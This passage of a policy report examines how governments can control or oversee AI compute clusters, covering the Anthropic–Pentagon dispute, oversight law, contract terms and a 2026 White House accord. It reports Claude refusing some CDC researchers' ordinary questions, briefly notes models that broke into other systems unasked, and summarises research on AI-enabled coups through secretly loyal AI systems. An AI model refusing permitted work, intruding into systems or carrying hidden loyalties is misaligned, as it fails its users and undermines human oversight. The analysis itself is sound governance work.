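An unlawful seizure might achieve its purpose before a court could stop it. The Supreme Court ruled very quickly on Truman's order to seize the steel mills, but that still took 55 days. A large cluster could finish a major training run in about fifteen days, and officials could copy the trained model much faster than that. A court could order them to return the cluster and delete the model, but it would be hard to prove that no copy remained.

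### Conditions on land, permits and finance

A government can get more cooperation by offering companies something they want. In early 2025, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed "Special Compute Zones", in which the federal government would speed up permits, provide land and help finance new power plants for clusters of at least five gigawatts. In return, companies would have to protect their most important AI technology against theft by foreign governments.

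The institute argues that companies spend too little on security because they are racing each other. A company that slowed down to build defences against China's best hackers could fall behind. If all of them had to meet the same security standard to get electricity quickly, none would fall behind the others by meeting it. The companies would also need help from US intelligence agencies, which know more about such attackers.

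The institute's cost figures help explain why quick access to power is worth so much. It put the cost of building a data centre at about $45,000 per H100, or $11,250 a year over four years. Electricity cost only about 5% as much, or roughly $560 a year. If the chips arrive and the power comes a year late, the owner loses about twenty times what a year's electricity would have cost. Companies might therefore accept strict security rules to get power a year earlier, but few would do so for cheaper power.

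The legal basis is fairly ordinary, since the government can set terms in a lease of its own land and Congress has authorised various federal loans for energy projects. The institute also wants the government to use the Defense Production Act. The act could help with gas turbines, because a priority order could move a power plant up the manufacturer's waiting list. It is less clear that the act could speed up permits, because a priority order affects the sequence in which companies fill contracts but does not change environmental law.

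When the institute wrote, a five-gigawatt cluster would have been about 50 times larger than the biggest in operation. It would now be about three times larger than Colossus 2, which suggests that companies have built very quickly without a special zone. A company that uses private land and its own gas turbines may need few federal permits, so it could decline the offer and the security rules attached to it. Companies can also build in the Gulf states, although they would then need US export licences for the chips.

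The government would also need a credible way to enforce its conditions after the cluster is built. It is unlikely to shut down a cluster worth tens of billions of dollars because the owner missed a security inspection. Smaller penalties that grow with each breach, such as a higher rent or loan rate, would be easier to use. The government could try such penalties in the Savannah River lease, which is not yet final.

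### The Anthropic contract

As a buyer, the government can ask for almost any lawful terms, but it can't normally make a company agree to them. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic would not accept the clause without exceptions. The resulting dispute was about a model, but the government could use the same powers against a company that rents out clusters.

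The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

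These limits were only contract terms. After the Pentagon or one of its contractors had installed a model, Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. If Anthropic had found out that the Pentagon had broken the terms, it could have gone to court or withheld its next model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its limits on lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months.

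On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from everyone who worked with the Pentagon. Alternatively, he could use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential and compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Judge Lin later pointed out that a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a threat to it.

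Hegseth never carried out the second threat, so no court has ruled on whether it would have worked. Anthropic could have argued that the limits were part of its regular terms of sale, which a priority order must respect. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same model and that only the contract terms would change. The Pentagon's case would have been much weaker if it had needed Anthropic to train a new version to do things Claude refused to do, since Anthropic had never sold such a product.

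Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and others would have up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Taken literally, that sentence could have deprived Anthropic of the computing it rents, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the Pentagon. Amazon, for example, would have had to choose between its military business and renting New Carlisle to Anthropic. The government may therefore be able to put more pressure on an AI developer through the company that rents it clusters than through the government's own contract with the developer.

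### Two designations and two courts

The formal designation, issued on 3 March, was narrower than Hegseth's post. It barred Anthropic from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department. Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
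| What the risk is | Sabotage or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage or other manipulation of a technology product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Result | Judge Lin cancelled the designation on 27 August 2026 | The court upheld the designation on 25 September 2026 |

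Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also said the company had become hostile in the press and had wanted a say in operational decisions. In court, the government gave up the claim that Anthropic could access a model after delivery. On the morning of 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Judge Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

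The judge ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found that Hegseth had no legal power to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), she issued a permanent injunction and refused to delay it. She did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, since nobody disputed that it could choose another supplier.

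The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against court interference in military purchasing during a war. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges worried about the model itself. Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every large AI model is unpredictable in this way, including those the Pentagon planned to use instead of Claude.

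The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, based her argument more on whether the government could trust Anthropic. *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (Axios, 2026) reports her warning that the company might add new limits later. Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that doesn't trust a supplier can simply stop buying from it.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in September, accepted that Anthropic might have good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks, as Anthropic does, could count as manipulating the product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson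 disagreed and thought the law required malicious intent, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

The majority also cited two incidents as evidence that Claude might fail the military, but both look weaker in Judge Lin's account. Claude had refused some questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but they were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply an altered version later. This could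 happen, but the Pentagon tests every new model before using it.

The two rulings don't directly contradict each other, because they interpret different laws. The Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors from using it in their work for the department, while the rest of the federal government can still buy it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). No decision had been reported by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full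 court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. But full courts rarely agree to rehear cases, so three reversals in eight years are only modest evidence that this one will.

### Who should limit lawful military use

The Pentagon mainly argues that a company should not be able to forbid a lawful use, because voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws, while nobody elected Amodei. It would also be dangerous for a commander to depend on the company's permission in the middle of an operation. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to phone the company to ask for an exception to its limits.

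Michael also argues that the limits hurt military suppliers. In November he said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, so weapons makers couldn't use Claude for their work, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits Judge Lin called undisputed.

Anthropic said it knew better than its customer how Claude fails. It had tested the model and did not think Claude was reliable enough to kill people without human supervision. Amodei also argued that surveillance law was out of date, because AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways lawmakers never considered. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he offered several times to help it move to another supplier.

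The democratic argument is a good argument for limits set by Congress. It is a weaker defence of "any lawful use", because the executive's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret and with little chance of a court ruling. But Anthropic's limits weren't democratic either. If every supplier wrote its own list, the Pentagon would have to follow dozens of different rules, and a supplier's new chief executive could change its rules. It would be better for Congress to set the limits on surveillance.

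Reliability is different, since a manufacturer that knows how much weight its helicopter can carry should say so. The buyer may decide to take the risk in an emergency, but the manufacturer has the right to refuse to promise that the helicopter will fly.

### What the dispute shows about bargaining power

The Pentagon contract alone gave the government little power over Anthropic. It was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times as much, when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The ban on contractors was a much bigger threat because it affected Anthropic's other customers. The company says it lost billions of dollars in business, although no court has confirmed the amount.

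Anthropic's power came from the quality of its product. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, so it expected that changing supplier could take that long. It used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had failed, according to Freedom Bunker, which cites CNBC. Other agencies kept buying from Anthropic. The Energy Department's top technology official said that "everybody wants" Claude, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*. The National Security Agency, itself part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

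The Pentagon did not get unrestricted use of Claude, and Anthropic lost its military contracts. The Pentagon could reject Anthropic's limits because, as Hegseth told Amodei, it had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits or try the Defense Production Act. Anthropic could afford to lose the contracts because most of its customers were outside the military. A small company that earned half its revenue from the Pentagon would probably have agreed to its terms.

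The case may also affect contracts that never reach a court, because other suppliers have now seen how much trouble a refusal can cause, and some may drop limits they would otherwise have asked for. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*, the government could use the September ruling against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs. These might include a cloud company whose terms forbid certain work on its clusters. The government would need a somewhat different argument in that case, because a cloud company doesn't train its chips to refuse tasks.

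### Profit, votes and vetoes

Governments can also seek influence by owning shares. Ordinary shares carry a claim on profit and a vote at shareholder meetings. A "golden share" gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, often with no claim on profit.

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants that Congress had already funded. The government gained a claim on Intel's profits but no seat on the board, and it promised to vote with the board on most matters. Intel still decides which customers' chips it makes.

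The US Steel deal, two months earlier, was nearly the reverse. The Japanese company Nippon Steel wanted to buy US Steel, and the president can block foreign takeovers that threaten national security. In return for approval, the government received a golden share, which pays no dividends but lets the president appoint one director and veto plans to move the headquarters, transfer production abroad or close certain plants early. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration objected.

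| Holding | Claim on profit | Vote | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Yes, about 10% | Mostly follows the board | No |
| US Steel golden share | No | Appoints one director | Yes, on listed decisions |
| OpenAI's reported proposal | Probably, on 5% | Not known | Not known |

*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes a reported proposal for the government to receive 5% of OpenAI, so that citizens share in the gains from AI. The stake could be very valuable, but the government would receive cash only when OpenAI paid dividends or when the government sold its shares. A young company that spends all its income on new clusters may pay no dividends for many years. A 5% vote would also rarely decide anything unless the other shareholders were almost evenly split.

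Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed creating a public fund by law. Congress could try to require companies to hand over shares, which a president can only bargain for. The companies would probably call this a seizure of property without compensation, and Congress might answer that it was a tax paid in shares. Either way, a fund designed to collect profits would not need a say over what runs on a cluster.

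A golden share would be the most useful of these holdings for controlling a cluster, because it could let the government veto a sale to foreign owners or a move abroad. It would cover security, inspection and the right to stop a computing run only if its terms listed them, and a contract could provide the same rights without any shares. The US Steel deal would also be hard to repeat with an American AI company, because the president had bargaining power only while a foreign buyer needed his approval.

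### Shareholder, customer and regulator at once

A government that owns shares in an AI company may also buy its services and write the safety rules it must follow. If the company is worth $1 trillion and the state owns 5%, the state's shares are worth $50 billion. If a new safety rule then delayed the company's next model and its value fell by 10%, the state would lose $5 billion on paper. Officials might still adopt the rule, but the shares would give them a reason to hesitate. They might also favour the company over a competitor with a better bid.

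Kalash recommends separating the government's roles as shareholder, regulator and customer. An independent public fund would hold the shares, with few or no voting rights, and the departments that regulate or buy AI would have no part in managing the shares. The company would get no protection from competition law and no promise of public contracts or a rescue. This would deal with much of the problem, although ministers would still know that a strict rule could reduce the fund's value.

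Separating the roles is harder with a golden share, because the government holds it in order to interfere. If the president can veto the closure of a cluster, officials may find it difficult to let the company fail, even if a competitor could run the same machines better. Kalash suggests asking for more specific protections, such as a duty to keep critical public services running and the right to use essential models if the company collapses. For a national cluster, the government could add a right to take over the lease and hire the engineers, which it could use without owning any part of the company.

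## Public oversight of contracted clusters

When a lease, a veto or a priority order gives officials power over a cluster, the public needs a way to check how they and the companies they hire use that power.

### Who answers to whom

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability more narrowly than people often do when they use the word for almost anything good about a government. Under this definition, an actor, such as an agency or a company, has a duty to explain its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, which can include bad publicity or the loss of a job. An actor that cannot face any consequences is only providing information.

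Accountability requires more than publishing facts. If the Department of Energy published what share of Lux's cost it and its partners each paid, that transparency would let outsiders work out whether the public got a good deal. To hold the officials accountable, a congressional committee would also need the power to call them in, ask why they accepted the terms, and cut their budget if the answer was poor.

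Several bodies could play this part for an American cluster.

| Body | Who answers to it | What it can do about a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | The contractor that runs a laboratory | Cut the fee, stop the work or replace the contractor |
| Congress | The department | Cut its budget or change the law |
| GAO and inspectors general | The department and, within limits, its contractors | Publish findings and recommend changes |
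| Courts | The department and companies | Order them to act, stop or pay |
| A company's board | The company's managers | Dismiss them |
| Researchers who use the cluster | Nobody, unless the terms of use say so | Complain or leave |

Bovens points out that auditors can expose waste but usually can't make anyone stop it. They depend on parliament to press the minister, who then presses the agency. In 2016, for example, GAO warned about the lack of competition for laboratory contracts, but it could not stop the energy department from renewing Argonne's without competition in 2026.

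### Budgets and auditors

The main American oversight tools work well for some kinds of cluster and badly for others. The table compares the state-owned Frontier, the co-financed Lux, and computing that an agency rents from a cloud company.

| Instrument | Frontier | Lux | Rented service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriations | Congress funds nearly everything | Companies fund an undisclosed share | Congress funds it, often within a larger budget |
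| Audits | The laboratory's full accounts | The public side, and partners as far as the deal allows | Records that directly concern the contract |
| Records requests | Most laboratory records | The same, minus partners' confidential terms | What the agency holds, minus confidential terms |
| Bid protests | Rarely possible | Rarely possible | Usually possible |

Under the US Constitution, nobody may spend money from the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it. The energy department had to ask Congress for Frontier's money year after year, and the reports that accompany spending bills have often named an amount for Oak Ridge's computing facility. Another law normally requires officials to pay any money they receive into the Treasury, which stops agencies from raising their own funds. But Congress has made exceptions that let the energy department accept gifts and its laboratories charge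 outside customers.

These exceptions do little harm when the sums are small, but they would make a $6 billion centre much harder for Congress to stop. Congress can block a project it funds by doing nothing, whereas it would have to pass a law to block one that investors fund. The Genesis Mission already has company pledges worth twice the budget request that Congress refused.

A rented service can escape attention when an agency pays for it out of a general technology budget, where a $20 million computing bill has no separate line.

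GAO can demand an agency's records and sue if the agency refuses. At Oak Ridge, it can examine almost all costs because the government reimburses them. Its access to a cloud company's records is much narrower. The standard terms for commercial services have long let GAO see records that directly concern the contract, but they don't require the supplier to create records it wouldn't otherwise keep. If the company never logged which of its employees could open an agency's files, GAO can't check who had access from the company's records. The government also usually exempts commercial services from its rules on disclosing costs, so it knows the price it pays but not the company's profit.

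An audit may be the most practical way to learn the public's share of Lux's cost. GAO could get at least the government's spending figures from the department and the laboratory, although it might have to leave the partners' figures out of its published report.

Each large department also has an inspector general, who investigates waste and fraud, can subpoena documents from contractors, and reports to Congress as well as to the head of the department. The president can dismiss inspectors general but must by law give Congress 30 days' notice. In January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 of them, including the energy department's, without giving that notice. Later that year a federal judge ruled that the dismissals she reviewed were unlawful, but she did not reinstate the inspectors.

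### Records requests and trade secrets

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The energy department's rules extend this to records a contractor holds, if the contract makes them government property. That covers most records a laboratory contractor creates, though not some personnel and purchasing files.

The public usually cannot obtain a cloud company's records under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that researchers' data were not agency records, even though the government had paid for the research and had the right to obtain the data, because the agency had never requested them. Likewise, a cloud company's maintenance logs would normally stay private until the agency took copies.

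An agency may still be able to withhold records it has under the fourth exemption of the US Freedom of Information Act, which covers trade secrets and confidential business information. Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* explains that for decades, courts treated business information as confidential only if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

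The Supreme Court dropped that test in 2019, so the owner of information no longer has to prove substantial competitive harm for it to count as confidential. The case began when a South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps, and a grocery trade association fought the request. SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* reports that six of the nine justices held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The other three would have kept some requirement of harm.

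Before the ruling, the department would have had to argue that a rival could hurt AMD by learning what share of Lux it had paid for. That would have been a hard case to make about one percentage for a whole machine. Now it may be enough that AMD keeps the figure to itself and that the department promised to do the same. (A 2016 law still requires agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold a record, but judges disagree about what that means for business information.)

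Under the ruling, an agency can still refuse to promise secrecy and can put a clause in the contract that makes the cost shares and access terms public. A company that signs such a clause can't easily claim later that it keeps those terms private. The agency has to act early, because if it promises secrecy and then discloses the terms, it may break another statute that punishes officials for disclosing companies' secrets.

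### Protests and "other transactions"

A company that loses a government competition can file a bid protest with the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which decides within 100 days. The agency usually has to pause the contract in the meantime. In recent years about half of protesters obtained some relief, either because GAO agreed with them or because the agency changed course before GAO ruled. Protesters act from self-interest, but they know the market and have good reason to look for mistakes that officials would prefer not to disclose.

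Bid protests work best for rented services, because the agency itself signs the contract. They are of little use for a machine like Frontier, because UT-Battelle bought it in its own name and GAO doesn't normally hear complaints about a contractor's purchases. The state-owned machine therefore gets less scrutiny from rival suppliers than a rented one would. Lux may have had no losing bidders. A chipmaker that wanted to object to the Lux deal would first have to persuade GAO that it was a purchase rather than some kind of partnership.

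US officials use the term "other transactions" for agreements that are neither ordinary purchasing contracts nor grants. These agreements are designed to avoid most of the purchasing rules so that they attract companies that the usual paperwork would put off. Congress first allowed them for NASA in 1958 and later for the Pentagon, the energy department and a few other agencies. OpenAI's $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in June 2025 was an other transaction.

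These agreements require less paperwork partly because they are subject to less oversight. When a company files a protest, GAO generally reviews only whether the agency was entitled to use such an agreement. The Pentagon must give GAO audit access to prototype projects worth more than $5 million, but it can waive the requirement, and companies without other recently audited government work are exempt. The Pentagon can also withhold companies' proposals from the public for five years.

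GAO's limited check can still matter. In 2018 the Army turned a small prototype agreement with REAN Cloud, a firm that moved computer systems to the cloud, into a production deal worth up to $950 million. Oracle protested, and GAO found that the Army had no right to skip a competition because the original agreement had not provided for a follow-on deal and REAN had not finished the prototype. The Pentagon, which had already cut the deal to $65 million, then cancelled it.

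### Decisions that only officials may make

US law reserves inherently governmental functions for federal employees. A 1998 act defines them as functions "so intimately related to the public interest" that government employees must perform them. Some tasks, such as commanding troops, qualify by their nature. For other tasks, White House guidance from 2011 bars a contractor from committing the government to one of several possible courses unless existing policy already limits the choice and an official can review the result.

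The largest programme for allocating time on Frontier, at Oak Ridge, passes this test. Outside scientists rank the proposals, and laboratory staff allocate about 60% of the machine's hours under published criteria, for a purpose the department has approved. Reserving half of Lux for paying users is a different kind of decision because it determines how much public science the machine can do. An official should therefore make that decision and be ready to defend it.

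Approving a training run is usually just scheduling, but an official should decide when there is more than one reasonable answer, no policy settles the question, and the public bears the risk. One example is a university's request to train a model on virus data when the model might help somebody make a virus more dangerous.

Officials can't review every job, so the government would need to set a size threshold for review. If Fernhill's 50,000 chips are H100s, a run of 10²⁵ operations would occupy the whole cluster for about three days, so at most about 126 runs a year could reach that size. A small office could review all of them. A much smaller run on the virus data could also be dangerous but would fall below the threshold, so the rules would also have to list sensitive subjects.

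A contractor can do the technical work of safety testing, but the government should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable to the public. Medicines are already regulated this way, with companies running the trials and Food and Drug Administration officials deciding on approval. In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump asked AI developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The period in an earlier draft was 90 days. A month may be enough for officials who have their own testers, but officials who don't will probably adopt whatever their contractor recommends, which in practice leaves the decision to the contractor.

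The rule about governmental functions covers only work that the government contracts out. If a cloud company trains its own model on the half of a site that an agency hasn't rented, the company decides whether to approve the training.

### What academic users asked of Argonne

Researchers have more specific concerns than the general public because they need time on the machine. When Argonne asked for ideas about its privately financed centre, CASC wanted more than the affordable tier for universities. It warned that a powerful machine would fail the country if only well-staffed institutions could work out how to get access. It asked for quick account set-up, simple ways for beginners to get a first result, and regional computing hubs that could reserve capacity for several small institutions. It also asked that private partners support student training and that research-computing staff help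 write the partnership terms from the start.

CASC's members would run many of those hubs, so they have an interest in the answer. They also know from experience where new users give up.

Taking part in discussions before the terms are written is useful, but Bovens would call it participation rather than accountability, because nobody has yet done anything that needs explaining. To provide accountability, the terms could require the operator to publish how many hours each kind of user received. If the operator had promised universities 20% of the time and delivered 15%, a committee of users could ask why, and the laboratory could withhold part of its payment. Without such a penalty, commercial customers who pay more would tend to displace the universities.

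### When the state judges its own project

A cluster does not necessarily become more accountable as the state owns more of it. The Atomic Energy Commission is the standard cautionary example. A 1954 law made the commission responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and ensuring its safety. The same five commissioners funded reactor research, encouraged companies to build plants, and licensed those plants.

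By the early 1970s few people outside the industry trusted the Atomic Energy Commission to both promote and regulate nuclear power. In 1971 a federal appeals court wrote that the commission's approach to a new environmental law made "a mockery of the Act". At long hearings in 1972 and 1973, engineers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they had doubts about reactors' emergency cooling systems and that their superiors had played them down. The 1973 oil crisis added another reason to split the commission, because the White House wanted one agency to develop every source of energy. Congress did so in October 1974, giving safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and weapons to a forerunner of the Department of Energy.

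Secrecy made matters worse on the military side. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the bomb programme injected 18 patients with plutonium, mostly without telling them what it was. A 1947 commission memo ordered officials to keep papers on human experiments secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. Most of the details came out only in the 1990s.

Even after the split, the energy department still regulates safety at most of its own nuclear sites. In 1988 Congress created an independent board to oversee the weapons plants, but gave it the power only to make recommendations. A year later the FBI raided Rocky Flats to look for environmental crimes. The government owned the plant, which made bomb parts near Denver, and the company Rockwell operated it. Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. The case shows that the law can be enforced at a state-owned plant,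 though enforcing it there took an FBI raid.

The energy department's position is now somewhat like the old commission's. It promotes AI through the Genesis Mission, buys clusters for it, and has experts who test AI models for nuclear risks. If it trained a leading model of its own, its staff shouldn't make the final decision on whether the model was safe.

Handing the cluster to a company would not remove this conflict of interest. Most of the reactors the commission licensed belonged to private utilities, and it was still lenient with them because it had a duty to promote their industry and wanted it to grow. A department that has staked its reputation on a partnership with Nvidia or AMD may be just as reluctant to find fault with that partnership.

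### Control by a few people

A more extreme worry is that whoever controls the best AI could use it to take over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the fullest case for this. A summary of the report starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fire and civil servants to carry out orders, and fall if enough of them refuse. AI that was better than the best human experts at planning, weapons design and hacking could do much of that work instead, so their refusal would matter much less.

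Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. An institution's leaders could build an AI workforce that is loyal only to them. Somebody could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Or a few people could have sole access to the most dangerous capabilities. The people most likely to try are the heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, even in established democracies. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, and to avoid merging AI development into a single project unless that is necessary to reduce some other danger.

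The argument depends on AI that is better than top experts at those tasks, and on people giving it access to real weapons and institutions. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely any of this is, but there is still a real gap in the usual forms of oversight. Audits and hearings take place after the event, and a successful coup would remove the auditors, so protection against one has to work beforehand.

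A contract could divide control of a cluster by requiring two separate organisations to both approve any very large run or any change to how a model treats orders. A would-be dictator would have to win over several of Fernhill's six decision-makers, so its structure offers some protection even though it looks untidy. Dividing control does slow decisions in an emergency, though. A private operator can add protection, since it may refuse an order that officials would obey, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. But a company whose chief executive controls both the cluster and the model needs at least as much oversight as a president.

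### Contract terms and their costs

A government can fix many of these weaknesses in the contract. Suppose an agency rents 5,000 chips for $140 million a year, the price estimated earlier. The costs below are rough guesses that assume each specialist costs $300,000 a year.

| Term | What the public side gets | Extra cost | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit access | Its own auditors can inspect the site and records | $1 million a year | The supplier fears for its secrets |
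| Logs | A record of who ran what, on how many chips, and who used administrator passwords | $600,000 a year for two people to read them | Logs may reveal unpublished research |
| Incident reports | Prompt notice of break-ins, thefts and models that exceed their limits | $600,000 a year for two people to follow up | The supplier may define "incident" narrowly |
| Step-in right | The agency or a substitute can run the cluster if the operator fails | $3 million a year for ten engineers on standby | Lenders want to step in first |
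| Exit right | An early end to the contract, with the data and help in moving | A one-off fee of perhaps $64 million | The fee may be too high to pay |

The first four terms together cost $5.2 million a year, or under 4% of the rent. If every chip reports one kilobyte every ten seconds, 5,000 chips produce about 16 terabytes of logs a year, which would cost roughly $4,000 to store for a year at two cents per gigabyte per month. The main expense is staff who can interpret the logs, and collecting them is wasted effort if the agency hires nobody to read them.

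Suppliers have little reason to object to incident reporting, since the Pentagon already gives its contractors 72 hours to report a cyber incident that affects its data. The definition of an incident should include cases in which a model breaks into other systems without being asked to, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed such cases, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

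A step-in right is worth paying for only if the operator's staff and software can stay with the cluster. If they also serve the supplier's other customers, the agency should spend the money on its exit right instead.

The exit fee is the largest and least certain figure. At $79,200 a chip, the supplier has spent $396 million. After two years of the chips' six-year life, it still has $264 million to recover. If it could sell the chips for $200 million, it would be $64 million short and would want the agency to pay the difference. In a shortage like the one in early 2026, it might lose nothing, so the contract should base the fee on what the chips are worth when the agency leaves.

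### The White House accord

The most prominent recent promise of oversight is not a contract. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of checks:

- Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure that they don't hack into systems.
- An internal team confirms that this monitoring works.
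- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently.
- A committee of independent directors receives the reports and sees that managers fix any problems.

The accord has no legal force. Basu (2026) summed up its terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. However, the signatories wrote that it might later make sense to turn the accord's steps into law, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

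The accord now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the White House's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by 31 December, and committed to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to hold their first compliance reviews by the same day. None of these deadlines has passed, so it is too early to say whether the companies will meet them.

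| Contract term | Closest promise in the accord |
|---|---|
| Audit access | An outside auditor, but one that the company hires |
| Logs | Monitoring of models, with no duty to keep or share records |
| Incident reports | Reports to the company's own directors |
| Step-in right | None |
| Exit right | None |

The accord creates some accountability in the narrow sense, because managers will have to explain themselves to directors who can question and dismiss them. Bovens accepts that an organisation can impose such a duty on itself. But the directors answer to shareholders, and no public body has the right to see the auditor's report.

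The audit's value also depends on the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then declare them sound, or agree to leave the worst risks out of its review. Desai's company sells audits of this kind and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these definitions. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single testing method, so two companies could both keep the promise and learn very different amounts.

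The accord also leaves a gap in the oversight of clusters, because it covers companies that train and deploy models but not companies that own the machines. Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft, none of which signed, own three of the five largest American sites, with about 54% of the five sites' computing capacity. The accord still covers the models that OpenAI and Anthropic train there, but not who holds the administrator passwords or what the owners do if a customer's model misbehaves.

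The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead their customers, so a company that breaks a public promise, such as by advertising independent audits it never holds, might face legal consequences. The government has a more dependable option as a buyer and landlord. It can write the four layers into its own contracts, name the auditors it will accept, require them to send their reports to the contracting agency, and withhold payment if the reports don't arrive.

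## Whether governments will build or take over the largest clusters

The White House accord leaves the largest clusters with their owners. People disagree about how long governments will accept that, and three forecasts for the end of 2030 cover most of the disagreement:

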